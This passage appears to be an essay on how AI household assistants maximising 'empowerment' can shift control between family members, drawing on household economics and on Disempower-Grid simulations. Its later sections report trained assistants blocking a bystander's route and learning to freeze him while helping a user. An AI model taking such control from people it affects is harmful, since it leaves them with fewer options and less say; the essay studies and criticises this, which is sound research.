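The earlier budget example shows how the test works. Ana and Ben earn €2,000 each, and Ana cares more than Ben about spending on the child. If Ana controlled all €4,000, she would spend €2,667 on the child, while Ben would spend €2,000. When they cooperate with equal weights, they spend €2,400, which lies between the two. If each instead decides separately how much of their own income to contribute, each relies partly on the other's contribution, and the child gets only €1,600. Ana then spends €800 on herself and Ben spends €1,600 on himself. Both would prefer €2,000 for the child, €700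 for Ana and €1,300 for Ben, but neither can bring this about by changing only their own contribution.

A couple is therefore probably not cooperating if it spends less on the child than either parent would choose alone. Exceptions can occur when one parent cares so little about the child's meals that only the other contributes, but the researchers considered this unlikely here.

The researchers recruited 424 couples and gave them 11 choices between cash and nutritious meals for one of their children, aged 6 to 14. The budgets ranged from 200 to 900 Kenyan shillings, or about $2 to $9, and the price of a week's meals also varied. Husbands and wives first chose separately, then made the same choices together and decided how to split any cash. The researchers then drew one of each couple's 33 choices at random and carried it out. They also included a 10% chance that a computer would make the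 choice, so nobody could be sure what their spouse had chosen in private.

Wives spent an average of 32% of the budget on meals when on their own, husbands spent 37%, and couples together spent 35%. Fewer than 5% of the observations matched the noncooperative prediction that couples would spend less than either parent would alone. Wives kept 36% of the joint budget as cash, and husbands kept 30%.

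Cherchye, Chiappori and colleagues also tested whether any stable preferences could explain each couple's choices. The joint choices of 93.8% of couples fitted the collective model exactly, but 88% also fitted the unitary model. Most couples' choices could therefore have come from a single person, and the collective model's small advantage may only mean that its test was easier to pass. When they tested all 33 choices together, only 49.9% of couples fitted the collective model.

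That stricter test assumes that each spouse's preferences were the same in private and joint choices, and that neither cared directly about what the other consumed. If Ben dislikes Ana spending money on cigarettes, the couple could fail the test without wasting anything. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against cooperation. The published version of *Feed the children* (2025) still reports strong support for the collective model.

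However, the experiment made cooperation easy. The spouses sat together, saw the whole budget and made a single choice. Neither could hide money or keep what they had promised to contribute. The results show that most couples can avoid waste under those conditions, but not that they do so when each partner receives money separately.

In their 2026 review, Cherchye and colleagues describe departures from efficiency as typically modest compared with the evidence for efficient behaviour. This conclusion calls for some caution because they rely partly on the Nairobi experiment, which all three of them helped to run, and partly on studies of consumption, which would miss income that never reached the household budget.

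### Paying for control

Couples look less cooperative when researchers let each spouse decide separately. In *Unitary or Noncooperative Intrahousehold Model*, Fiala and He gave married people in Uganda 2,000 shillings each to invest. Each person could either double the money and receive 4,000 shillings in cash immediately, or triple it and have the research team give the 6,000 shillings to their spouse the next day. The stakes were about half a day's income for the average person.

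The experiment involved 731 couples. Among the spouses who chose first, 42% of men and 24% of women preferred the larger sum for their partner. In 38% of the couples with answers from both partners, both took the smaller sum. In 18%, both chose the larger sum, and in the other 44%, the partners chose differently. The article's text reverses the 38% and 18% figures, but its table supports the version given here, as does the fact that only about a third of those who chose first preferred the larger sum.

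If both partners took the cash, the household received 8,000 shillings instead of 12,000. A couple who trusted each other to share would have chosen the larger sums, whatever each wanted to buy. Fiala and He therefore treat a choice of the smaller sum as evidence against cooperation. Some people may have preferred immediate cash to a promise of payment the next day, although the researchers had already visited them four times and expected them to trust the offer. An efficient couple with different tastes would also choose the larger sum and then bargain over how to spend it, so that choice does not prove that a couple is unitary, contrary to what Fiala and He suggest.

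Iversen, Jackson and colleagues (2010), in *Do spouses realise cooperative gains*, also studied married couples in rural Uganda. They used public good games, in which people can keep money for themselves or put it into a common pool that makes the group richer. Spouses often gained less from cooperating than they could have, and opportunism was widespread. Women contributed less than men to the pool, but couples did better when women divided it.

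What spouses can see and discuss also affects what they do with money. Nava Ashraf (2009) tested this in the Philippines, and Fiala and He summarise her results. When men chose in private, they put the money into their own accounts. When their wives could see the choice, the men committed the money to their own consumption. A husband who expected his wife to claim any savings she could see had a reason to spend the money first. When the couple could talk, the men put the money into their wives' accounts.

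A study in Ethiopia by Bereket Kebede and colleagues, which Fiala and He also describe, found that giving couples more information about each other's money improved efficiency in only some versions of the experiment. Husbands overestimated how much their wives would contribute, and wives underestimated how much their husbands would. Couples can therefore fail to cooperate partly because they misjudge each other.

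These experiments may not be a good guide to Ana and Ben, who live in a richer country and can talk at any time. Cherchye, Chiappori and colleagues cite Alistair Munro, who reviewed laboratory studies and found that couples in most of them failed to maximise their joint earnings, though couples in richer countries usually came closer. They also cite a British experiment with lotteries in which couples' joint choices failed a test of Pareto efficiency, so couples in a rich country can choose inefficiently even when they decide together.

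### Who gains most from hiding money

The partner with less influence may have more to gain from secrecy. Suppose Ana and Ben divide any extra private money according to their influence, so Ana gets 25% and Ben 75%. If Ana receives a €100 bonus and tells Ben, she gets €25 of it. Hiding it would cost her €30, perhaps because she would have to leave it out of their joint savings or buy things he won't notice. She would still have €70, so she hides it.

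If Ben received the bonus, he would get €75 by declaring it and €70 by hiding it, so he would tell Ana. He would do this even if he were no more honest than she is, because he controls most of what happens to money in the joint account.

Zhang (2024) studied when partners hide income from each other. Jayachandran and Voena cite that research for the view that the least powerful family members may benefit most from hiding income. They report a similar conclusion from Ashraf and colleagues (2025) about people who misrepresent the burdens they face. If Ana says that working late exhausts her, Ben may not know whether she is exaggerating to avoid the school run, so he may ignore her even when she is telling the truth.

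Being found out can also be more dangerous for the weaker partner. The example leaves out this risk. A wife who fears her husband's anger may decide that €70 is not worth it. So having less influence increases what someone could gain by hiding money, but doesn't always make them more likely to hide it.

Some people use institutions to protect their money without keeping it entirely secret. In a rotating savings association, every member pays in regularly and members take turns receiving the whole pot. Siwan Anderson and Jean-Marie Baland (2002) modelled membership as a way for women to keep money from their husbands until they could afford a large purchase. If Ana joined, she would have to wait her turn for the money, but the delay could be worth it to her if Ben would otherwise spend it.

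*Private Information in the Family* (Bellue, Doepke and Tertilt, 2024) argues that what partners know about each other helps explain why some couples share their income much more equally than others. Earlier models attributed these differences to the partners' threat points when they married and to later changes in those threat points. If private information also matters, a couple could start dividing money differently when one partner learns more about the other's income, even if neither would live better alone than before.

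Bakhtiar, Fafchamps and colleagues (2025), in *To defer or to differ*, studied how married couples in Nigeria made decisions about household goods. Husbands and wives wanted similar things, but the wives preferred to leave the decision to their husbands even when this was costly. So a household can lose money because one partner avoids making a decision, as well as because both want to make it.

Ana and Ben's assistant could stop the waste in the bonus example by showing both partners every incoming payment. Ana could no longer hide her €100, and the household would save the €30 cost of hiding it. But the money she controls would fall from €70 to €25, while Ben would gain €75. If the assistant judged the change only by the household's total, it would count this as a €30 improvement.

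## The argument against treating a household as one principal

When the assistant showed both partners every payment, the household gained €30 but Ana lost control of €45. One partner can also lose while the total rises when the total measures control instead of money. Ana and Ben's assistant is instructed to increase the household's control over its life, which it can measure using empowerment, the formal measure of control. But if it computes empowerment for the household as a whole, it can raise the number while Ben loses all the control he had.

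### Control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the measure in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. They were looking for one quantity that almost any creature would do well to increase, and observed that sugar gives a bacterium more places it can reach, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Two actions can have the same result, and one action can have an uncertain result, so they treated the world as a communication channel instead of just counting the available actions. An agent sends a message by acting and receives it later through its senses. The more of the message it receives, the more control it has.

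Suppose Ana has a lamp with an on/off switch. Let A be what she does with the switch and S the state of the lamp that she then sees. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the lamp for someone who doesn't know what Ana did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they know. If she is equally likely to choose on or off and the lamp always matches her choice, H(S) is 1 bit and H(S | A) is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If a fault makes the lamp go on and off at random whatever she does, the mutual information is 0. If the lamp fails to match her choice 11% of the time, it is about half a bit.

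Mutual information also depends on Ana's habits. If she never touches the switch, her actions carry no information, even though she could turn the lamp off at any time. Empowerment removes this dependence by using whichever choice probabilities, p(a), make the mutual information as large as possible:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A can be a sequence of actions, and S is then what the agent senses after the last one. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a potential flow of information, so it reflects what Ana could do with the lamp, not what she usually does. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A heating dial with eight settings therefore gives 3 bits.

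Many researchers leave the maximum out of their measure of empowerment. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measure the information that people's actual actions carry, and call this effective empowerment. They add it up over time, giving later moments less weight. They leave out the maximum partly because an assistant can observe what Ana does but not everything she might have done, and partly because they want the assistant to widen the options people use, not every option that exists.

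The two versions can differ a lot. If Ana turns the lamp on nine evenings out of ten, the switch gives her 1 bit by the original measure and 0.47 bits by the effective one. Suppose Ben can override the heating schedule but does so only once a year, on the coldest day. The override gives him 1 bit a day by the original measure but only about 0.03 bits by the effective one, so an assistant that maximised effective empowerment would lose very little by removing it.

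### Helping without guessing

An assistant usually has to work out what a person wants before it can help. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that it could instead increase the person's empowerment, meaning their ability to control their surroundings. In their example, a robot operates several doors. It may open the wrong one if it tries to guess where the person is going, so it increases their empowerment instead by opening two doors that lead to different places. Opening a third that is too small for the person, or a fourth that leads to the same place as one already open, would not increase their empowerment further.

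Du and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated person trapped by four blocks in the middle of a grid. One assistant inferred the person's goal from their movements. When it considered only two possible goals and one was right, the person succeeded in every trial. The success rate fell to 55% when neither was right, and to 50% when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal. This assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. With a second assistant, which maximised empowerment, the person always succeeded but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the first assistant considered two goals that included the right one.

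The same team also tested a simplified version of the measure with real people trying to land a simulated spacecraft. The assistant learned to keep the craft stable, and the players landed it more often.

Myers and colleagues extended the approach to more complex settings, including a cooperative cooking game, and asked when it would help people get what they want. They proved that greater effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for a person's average reward if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the person can reach every state, and the possible goals are spread evenly over those states. The average is over all the goals the person might have, but Myers and colleagues note that these could also be the goals of different people. In that case, the average for Ana and Ben could be good even if the result for Ben is bad.

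More recently, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant completes the predictable parts and stops where the text becomes hard to predict, so the person can make the important design decisions. A family assistant that worked this way might reorder the usual milk and leave the holiday plans to the family. However, it would need to identify whose choices it was predicting, since the weekly order may be predictable only because Ana always places it.

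These methods all assist one person at a time. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* that assistive technologies are often used around caregivers and family members, and that increasing one person's empowerment may reduce someone else's. An assistant that serves the whole family could try to avoid this problem by maximising the family's empowerment instead.

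### Two people and three switches

Klyubin and colleagues allow an agent's action to combine what several of its limbs or devices do, and its observation to combine several senses. To compute household-level empowerment, we have to go further and combine two people. The household's action is then a pair, what Ana does and what Ben does, and we take the maximum over all ways of choosing such pairs. This is mathematically valid, but it is no reason to regard two people as one agent.

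Suppose Ana and Ben each control one lamp with an on/off switch, and both can see both lamps. Each has 1 bit. Together they can set the lamps in four combinations, so the household has 2 bits. The assistant then gives Ana's switch to Ben and later installs a third lamp that only he can control.

| Arrangement | Ana's empowerment | Ben's empowerment | Household-level empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
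| One switch each | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben gets Ana's switch | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben also gets a third switch | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The first change takes away all of Ana's control without affecting the household figure. The second raises the household figure by 50%, but Ana still has no control.

Household-level empowerment depends only on which combined actions lead to which results. When a switch passes from Ana to Ben, the same four combinations are still available, and only the person choosing them changes. The household's empowerment therefore depends on the total number of switches, just as the unitary model pools income so that the household's purchases depend on the sum of Ana's and Ben's incomes.

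This is exact only if Ben can operate a second switch as easily as Ana could. If he had time to flip only one, he could change the first lamp, the second or neither, and the household's empowerment would fall from 2 bits to 1.58. An assistant would then have a reason to leave the switch with Ana, unless an app let Ben set both lamps with one tap.

The household figure is also calculated as if its members coordinated perfectly. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end, and flipping either one changes the light. If Ana and Ben each flip their switch at random, neither can control whether the light ends up on, so each has an empowerment of 0. The household has an empowerment of 1 bit, because the measure treats the pair as choosing together. The figure would be the same for a couple who cooperated perfectly and a couple who kept undoing each other's choices.

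*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by calculating empowerment separately for each agent. Each agent acts to influence its own future, and the other agents' actions count as interference. Household-level empowerment is therefore one of several ways to extend the measure to a group.

Combining people's senses creates a further problem. Klyubin and colleagues count only those effects of an agent's actions that the agent can perceive. Suppose Ana can change the temperature of the study from her phone, but the app doesn't show her the result. Ben sits in the study and feels every change, but can't make one. Neither has any empowerment over the study, because Ana can't perceive her effects there and Ben can't act. Yet the household, treated as a single agent, has full control, since Ana acts and Ben feels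 the effect. With eight possible settings, this would add 3 bits to the household's score, even if Ana's choices made Ben uncomfortable.

### From the switches to the argument

The objection to a household-level goal has four steps:

1. Members of a household want different things, and who has control affects what the household does.
2. Household-level empowerment does not register which member has control.
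3. An assistant's actions can move control from one member to another.
4. An assistant can therefore increase household-level empowerment while one member loses control.

The comparison with the unitary model is an inference from the two definitions, not an established result in economics or computer science. Heitzig and Potham identify part of the problem, which is that research on empowerment as a goal for assistants does not address how to combine empowerment across several people. Yang and colleagues show formally how an assistant can reduce a bystander's empowerment, but their assistant serves a single user, so Ben would be a bystander and not part of the principal.

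The analogy is useful because both approaches leave out the same information. Chiappori and Mazzocco explain that an economist who treats the household as a "black box" can hardly predict how each spouse will react to a new divorce law. Similarly, an assistant with only a household-level figure cannot tell whether giving Ben the third switch is better or worse than giving it to Ana. It will probably choose whichever is easier, such as adding the lamp to an existing account. Its goal would not stop one person's control from growing with every new device.

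Unlike income pooling, which families can violate, the second step of the argument follows from the definition of household-level empowerment. No evidence about families could overturn it, except in cases like the one where Ben has time to flip only one switch. The conclusion follows from the second and third steps and the fact that the same change can both move control and add to the total. The first step explains why the loss matters.

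The weakest form of the third step needs little proof, since the assistant has already replaced the dial in the hall with an app on Ana's phone. Suppose the dial had eight settings and the app has eight for each of four rooms. The household's empowerment over the heating rises from 3 bits to 12, but Ben's falls from 3 bits to 0 while Ana is at work.

But one such action does not show that Ben loses overall. Yang and colleagues compare the assistant with a reference assistant in the same surroundings, and prove that a person loses empowerment if the harmful choices remove more of it than everything else adds. Suppose that over a winter Ana and Ben's assistant makes ten more choices that reduce Ben's control than the reference assistant would. If each reduces it by at least 0.2 bits and the assistant's other actions add at most 1 bit in total, he ends up at least 1 bit worse off. The proof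 does not depend on why the assistant makes these choices, so it also covers an assistant that is trying to help the household.

The result depends on what the app is compared with. The app gives Ben less control than the old dial did, but it might give him more than an assistant that changed the heating at random, because he could at least predict the temperature and dress for it. When an assistant is introduced into an existing home, the fairest comparison is probably with what each person could do before. Even then, the argument shows only that an assistant can disempower a member of the family. How often this happens depends on the assistant and the home, and simulations offer some evidence.

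### An inaccurate model can still be a reasonable goal

Evidence against the unitary model cannot by itself rule out a household-level goal, because a goal does not describe the family. For example, Ana and Ben could agree to save €10,000 without agreeing on what to buy with it.

The argument therefore needs the further premise that each member's control matters, not only the total. Heitzig and Potham adopt such a premise as an axiom. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to object to the heating app even if Ana and Ben pool every euro, because Ben has lost control whether or not the couple's spending changes.

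The economic evidence matters if a designer defends the household-level goal by saying that the family will make the same decisions whoever has the app. That defence fails for at least some families if what they buy depends on who receives the money. And even if a couple's total purchases stayed the same, Ana's share of them could fall from $5 to $1, as in the earlier example of transferable utility.

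In 1995, Harold Alderman and colleagues described requiring economists to derive household preferences from the members' own as "shifting the burden of proof". The same requirement seems reasonable for assistants. A designer who chooses a household-level goal should be able to explain how it follows from what the members want or have agreed to. "Save €10,000" could meet this standard, since both partners can see what they are agreeing to. "Increase the household's control" is less likely to meet it, because Ana and Ben could both say yes while each imagines being the one who has the app.

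### One objective for several people

A more technical reply is that the problem does not come from having a single objective. A household with fixed Pareto weights is unitary, yet it takes every member's preferences into account. An assistant could do the same with a single objective that included Ana's and Ben's empowerment separately.

This is correct, so the argument is only against treating Ana and Ben as one agent who chooses one combined action. It does not rule out a single goal that depends on how much control each of them has.

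But counting people separately is not enough. In the switch example, the sum of Ana's and Ben's empowerment is 2 at first, 2 after the transfer and 3 with the extra lamp. These figures match those for the household as a whole, so an assistant that maximised the sum could still leave Ana with nothing. If it added the square roots of their empowerment instead, the total would be 2 at first, 1.41 after the transfer and 1.73 with the third switch. Both new arrangements would score worse than the original, because one person's first bit counts for more than another's third. This rule is also a single fixed function, so the choice of function matters more than whether we call the household unitary.

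The partners' individual figures do not always add up to the household's. In the staircase example, each partner has 0 bits and the household has 1. The same can happen with a wardrobe that neither could carry alone. An assistant that considered only what each could do alone might see no value in helping them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could also measure a group's collective power, based on goals its members pursue together. An assistant could then give some weight to what Ana and Ben can do as a couple while still tracking what each can do separately.

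### When a transfer does no harm

Ben may not want to control the heating. He may trust Ana to keep the study warm and be glad not to have to think about it. In that case the app has moved control without making him worse off, and an assistant that insisted on giving it back would be a nuisance.

It matters whether Ben agreed to the transfer and whether he can reverse it. Suppose he has handed the heating to Ana but can take it back with one tap. If we consider only his next action, he seems to have no control over the temperature. Over two actions, he can take back control and then choose any of eight settings, so he has 3 bits of empowerment. With a long enough time horizon, the individual measure can therefore distinguish a revocable delegation from a real loss. Household-level empowerment is the same in both cases.

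Altruism is harder to assess. Suppose Ben has to message Ana whenever he is cold, and she always sets the temperature he asks for within the hour. His empowerment is still 3 bits over an hour, although it is 0 over ten minutes. The formal measure includes Ana's behaviour in Ben's surroundings, so it treats a helpful partner the same as a slow dial. If she stopped responding, perhaps after an argument, his empowerment would fall to 0 without any change in the app. Nobody could tell from the figure for an ordinary week that he had been relying on her goodwill.

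Some transfers are acceptable even though someone loses control and objects. Most people would think that Ana and Ben may stop their 14-year-old from using the joint account or turning the heating up to 30 degrees, even though this leaves the child with fewer options. The argument shows that a household-level goal conceals such losses, not that every loss is wrong. However, the assistant can't distinguish a parental limit from an accidental one if it doesn't record the loss.

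### Control in name and in practice

The cash transfer trials suggest that a payment in a mother's name may not give her control of the money, and the same could happen with devices. If the assistant registers the heating app in Ben's name but Ana knows the password and sets the schedule, Ben has gained very little.

This weakens the third step, since an assistant may move less control than its records suggest. It also makes Ben harder to protect. An assistant could count him as having 12 bits because he has an account, even if he never changes anything without Ana's approval. Effective empowerment would be more accurate here because it reflects what Ben does, but it would also give him a low score if he had full control and simply liked the temperature as it was. The same behaviour can mean that someone has no influence or no complaints, which is also a problem for economists who study household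 spending.

The null results from those trials do not show that transfers of control are harmless. Giving women control over their earnings had clearer effects than sending them payments. If that pattern carries over to AI assistants, their permissions matter more than whose name is on the account.

Control over devices also differs from income in that an assistant can often extend it to one member of the household without taking it from another. A euro that goes to Ana cannot also go to Ben, but the assistant could give Ben a login to the app and let Ana keep hers. They would still have to agree on a temperature, though Ben would no longer need permission to change it. Unequal access is therefore easier to avoid than an unequal division of income, and there is less excuse for it.

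If the assistant tells Ana everything that Ben buys, he loses some privacy but can still buy the same things. His empowerment may not fall at all, even though he now hesitates to buy a present or see a lawyer. A measure based on what people can do will leave out this loss unless it also accounts for how they expect others to react.

Finally, unlike euros, bits have no common unit of value, as in the example of the forty colour-changing bulbs. Evidence that control over income affects spending therefore makes it plausible that control over important devices affects family life, but it is little help in estimating how much a particular bit is worth.

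### Power and agency

Altruism and delegation both raise the question of whether it is enough for Ben to get what he wants. Jayachandran and Voena approach this question through agency, quoting the economist Amartya Sen's definition of an agent as "someone who acts and brings about change", and whose achievements we can judge by their own values. Ben might get his preferred temperature every day without being an agent in this sense.

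The Pareto weight in a collective model reflects how closely the household's choices match a person's preferences, but not who brought those choices about. Jayachandran and Voena give the example of parents who favour their sons over their daughters and give them more food, health care and education. The sons have a higher Pareto weight than the daughters but no more power, because the parents made the decisions.

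Empowerment has almost the opposite limitation. It measures how much a person's actions affect what happens, but not whether the person wanted the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate the general problem with controls rewired so that every choice leads to the wrong outcome. An observer can still learn just as much from the result about what the person was trying to do, but the person never achieves it. For example, a lamp that always does the opposite of what its switch indicates still gives 1 bit of empowerment.

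The table applies this to the heating in Ben's study, where he wants 22 degrees.

| How the temperature is set | Does Ben get 22 degrees? | Ben's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Ben turns a dial with eight settings | Yes | 3 bits |
| Ana keeps the room at 22 whatever Ben does | Yes | 0 bits |
| Ana changes it within the hour whenever Ben asks | Yes, after a wait | 3 bits over an hour |
| Ben turns a dial with scrambled labels | No, until he learns the new labels | 3 bits |

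In Jayachandran and Voena's concept of power, a person has power only if they influence the result and the result reflects what they want. Ben has power in the first row. In the second, he gets what he prefers without influencing the result. The third row is less clear, because he influences the result only as long as Ana agrees. In the last row, he influences the temperature but cannot yet use that influence to get warm.

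Their concept does not require people to make every decision themselves. Someone who gets the result she wants without the burden of deciding may be especially agentic, like the woman in their example who leaves the cooking to her husband. Unlike Ben in the second row, she chose the arrangement. If Ben had asked Ana to keep the room at 22 and could change his mind, his case would be like hers.

An assistant could put Ben in the second row without any help from Ana. Suppose it learns his tastes so well that it always keeps the study at 22 degrees, and then removes the dial because he no longer needs it. Ben's preferences are satisfied, but Jayachandran and Voena argue that most people would be dissatisfied with getting their preferred outcomes if they had no agency, because agency is valuable in itself. Ben would also be unable to change the temperature if he had a fever and wanted the room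 at 19.

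## Simulations of an assistant among several people

Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds, provides the most direct evidence on how often an assistant takes control from one person while helping another. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) introduced it in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, which they later revised with a fourth author, Zhang, and retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. The assistant in these worlds works for one person, the user, while a bystander does something else nearby. If Ana is the user, Ben is the bystander, so the results apply only indirectly to an assistant that is supposed to serve them both.

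### One assistant, two people and some boxes

Each world is a small grid, typically five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, in some versions after fetching a key. They can step in four directions, but they can't walk through each other or move the boxes. The rewards give them no reason to compete, because each earns a reward for reaching a goal whether or not the other does, and both can stand on the same goal square at once.

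Only the assistant can move the boxes. Yang and colleagues gave it four sets of abilities. In the first, it occupies a square and can push or pull the boxes next to it. In the second, it can only push, so it may be unable to undo a mistake. In the third, it has no body and can move any box on the grid. In the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

The assistant learned by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment, training for 1.25 million steps in episodes of 50 steps each. It had no information about either person's goal. The simulated people followed a fixed rule for finding the shortest path to their goals.

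To estimate empowerment, the program tries each of a person's possible first moves many times, lets everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and records where the person ends up. The more the final position reveals about the first move, the higher the estimate. The table shows the estimates for a single step, when the four moves are equally likely and nobody else is in the way.

| Where the person stands | Result of the four moves | Empowerment |
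|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Four different squares | 2 bits |
| Corridor, open at both ends | Two squares, or no movement | 1.5 bits |
| Corridor, with a box on one side | One square, or no movement | 0.81 bits |
| Boxed in on all sides | No movement | 0 bits |

Suppose Ana is boxed in and Ben is in the corridor. An assistant that pushes one of Ana's boxes into the corridor beside Ben raises her empowerment from 0 to 0.81 bits and lowers his from 1.5 to 0.81. An assistant that considers only Ana's empowerment has no reason to look for a place to put the box that would reduce Ben's less.

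### How the bystander lost control

Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if his empowerment over an episode is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant in the same grid. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

Under their theorem, which the example of Ben's winter illustrated, this must happen if the assistant's extra harmful choices harm the bystander more than the rest of its behaviour benefits him. Closing a corridor is one such choice if it helps the user and leaves the bystander with fewer places to go. The theorem does not establish whether an assistant will learn to make such choices.

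The assistant hindered the bystander in four grids that the researchers designed by hand, one for each set of abilities. In the first, it pushed a box to the right and blocked the hallway that the bystander needed. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because the blocked hallway did not affect the figure it was designed to increase.

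The bystander's rewards fell along with his options, because he lost a route he needed and so reached his goal less often.

An assistant can also harm someone by failing to act. Suppose a box blocks Ben's way and only the assistant can move it. An assistant that acts at random will sometimes move the box by accident. One that has learned to attend only to Ana may leave it there for the whole episode, making Ben worse off than he would be with the random assistant. An assistant with a body can also block a narrow passage by standing in it.

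In the fourth grid, the assistant learned to freeze the bystander and did so more often as training went on, although nobody had rewarded it for hindering him. The bystander can get in the user's way, so freezing him can give the user more freedom of movement.

The result did not depend on the exact measure of the user's options. Yang and colleagues tried three alternatives, such as counting the squares the user could reach, and each led the assistant to disempower the bystander in all four grids. But they chose these grids to make the contrast clear. Each has a bottleneck that only one person can pass at a time, and the user starts trapped in a corner.

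### Knowing the user's goal

For the revised study, the researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of the four sets of abilities. They also compared empowerment with goal inference, the more traditional approach, in which an assistant works out what the user wants and helps achieve it. According to the paper's appendix, the assistant that maximises the user's chance of reaching the goal can observe the goal. It therefore represents the best case of goal inference, in which the assistant never guesses wrong.

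The lowest and highest rates of disempowerment both occurred in the version where the assistant could freeze the bystander. In that version, the assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts, and the one that pursued the user's goal did so in 96%. With 100 layouts, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points for the first figure and 4 for the second, so chance cannot explain the gap.

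The rate is probably high because an assistant with a particular destination in mind can treat the bystander as an obstacle. If Ben might wander into the corridor that Ana is about to use, freezing him elsewhere removes the risk, and the assistant's objective does not include the effect on him. An assistant that maximises Ana's empowerment has less to gain from freezing Ben, because once she can move freely, freezing him adds little to the number of places she can reach.

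The most capable assistant also had the lowest rate, perhaps because more abilities give an assistant more harmless ways to help. An assistant that has to push boxes by hand may be able to free Ana only by pushing one into the corridor, while one that can move any box might open the other side. In the hand-built grids, the assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than the one that could also pull them, but harmed the bystander about as much.

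The choice of reference assistant may also lower the rate. An assistant that acts at random and can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander, which leaves him with less control than he would have with no assistant. A trained assistant that seldom freezes him can look good by comparison. The rate would not be 27% if the trained assistant were compared with no assistant instead.

The 96% figure is a reason not to replace empowerment with a careful model of Ana's wishes. Such a model could stop the assistant from giving her forty coloured light bulbs, but it would not protect Ben. An assistant that can predict exactly when Ana wants a hot bath may be more likely to turn off the heating in Ben's study.

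These rates also depend on how the researchers generated the layouts. The program started the user in a spot that boxes could close off, and placed the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path to his goal. The user therefore had a lot to gain from help, while the bystander started with a clear route that he could lose. The figures could be very different in a home where Ben needed help instead, or where neither of them did.

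### Counting both people

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. Yang and colleagues tested this joint objective in 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not block it with the box.

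The assistant with the joint objective learned to increase the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward than when the assistant served only the user, but the user earned significantly less.

These 106 layouts all had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and differed only in where the keys and goals were. The assistant could not see the goals, so it faced much the same problem each time. The result shows that the joint objective worked reliably in one floor plan, which is weaker evidence than success in 106 different ones.

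Maximising the sum of the two figures does not rule out a loss for one person, either. In the example of Ana and the corridor, their combined empowerment is 1.5 bits while she is boxed in and 1.62 bits after the assistant pushes the box beside Ben. If the assistant could free Ana only in that way, the joint objective would still favour it, although Ben would lose almost half of his control. The assistant would put the box somewhere harmless if it could, because the total would then be 2.31 bits.

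The user's loss is a problem if the user is the only client. In a 2025 paper for the Cognitive Science Society, Yang and colleagues apply the idea to caregiving, where an assistant may aim to support a person's general independence rather than help with one particular task. Their one-page abstract, which has no figures, reports that extending empowerment to several people lets an assistant "empower one person without harming another". The experiments with 106 layouts make that claim look too optimistic, since the person being helped did worse than with an assistant of their own.

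But it may be reasonable for the user to accept that loss. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies assistive robots, and who says that people will not use a device regularly unless it makes life much easier for the caregiver. A patient may therefore lose a robot that keeps blocking the kitchen door. In at least one layout, both people also had more empowerment and more reward with the joint objective than with an assistant that acted at random, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having an assistant.

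If Ana and Ben are both clients, Ana's lower reward does not count as a failure. The assistant has divided its help between them, and we can't tell from the total reward whether the division is fair. Yang and colleagues leave open whose interests should come first.

### How close the grid comes to a household

None of these assistants treated the two people as one agent. In the experiments where the bystander lost control, the assistant's objective left that person out, whereas a household-level goal includes Ben in the total.

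The joint objective is closer to household-level empowerment. When neither person's moves affect where the other ends up, the information in their combined moves is exactly the sum of the information in each person's moves, so the two measures give the same figure, as they did for Ana and Ben's lamps. When people get in each other's way, the measures can differ, but in a grid with only two people they should often favour similar actions.

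If so, the evidence mildly favours a household-level goal. The joint objective protected the bystander in the one floor plan where the researchers tested it, and an assistant that maximised household-level empowerment might have done so too.

However, the grid makes it hard to gain much by concentrating control in one person. This estimate gives someone with four possible moves at most 2 bits, so once Ana can move freely, the assistant can raise the total only by helping Ben. A house has no such limit, since the assistant can keep adding devices to Ana's app. Blocking a corridor also takes a route away from one person without giving it to the other, whereas control of a password or a payment limit can pass between partners. These experiments therefore largely omit the transfer of control that matters most to the argument.

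The simulated people also walk towards their goals and find another path if something is in the way, but unlike a real couple, they don't complain, ask the assistant to move a box or refuse to cooperate the next day. A real Ben could tell Ana that he was cold, and she could correct the assistant, which might make the harm smaller than in the simulation. But if he gave up asking and the assistant took his silence for consent, the harm could be harder to see.

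A fairer test would give each simulated person some devices, let the assistant reassign the devices, and compare household-level empowerment with objectives that count the members separately. Research on objectives for several people has begun to move in this direction. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an aggregate of individual people's power and includes a learning experiment in a gridworld. It lists redistribution of power between people as a possible side effect and says it is unclear whether this would be undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased the aggregate, though Ben might object to it. Heitzig and Potham's later objective is more averse to inequality, but they leave the empirical tests to a companion paper.

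### Language models with several users

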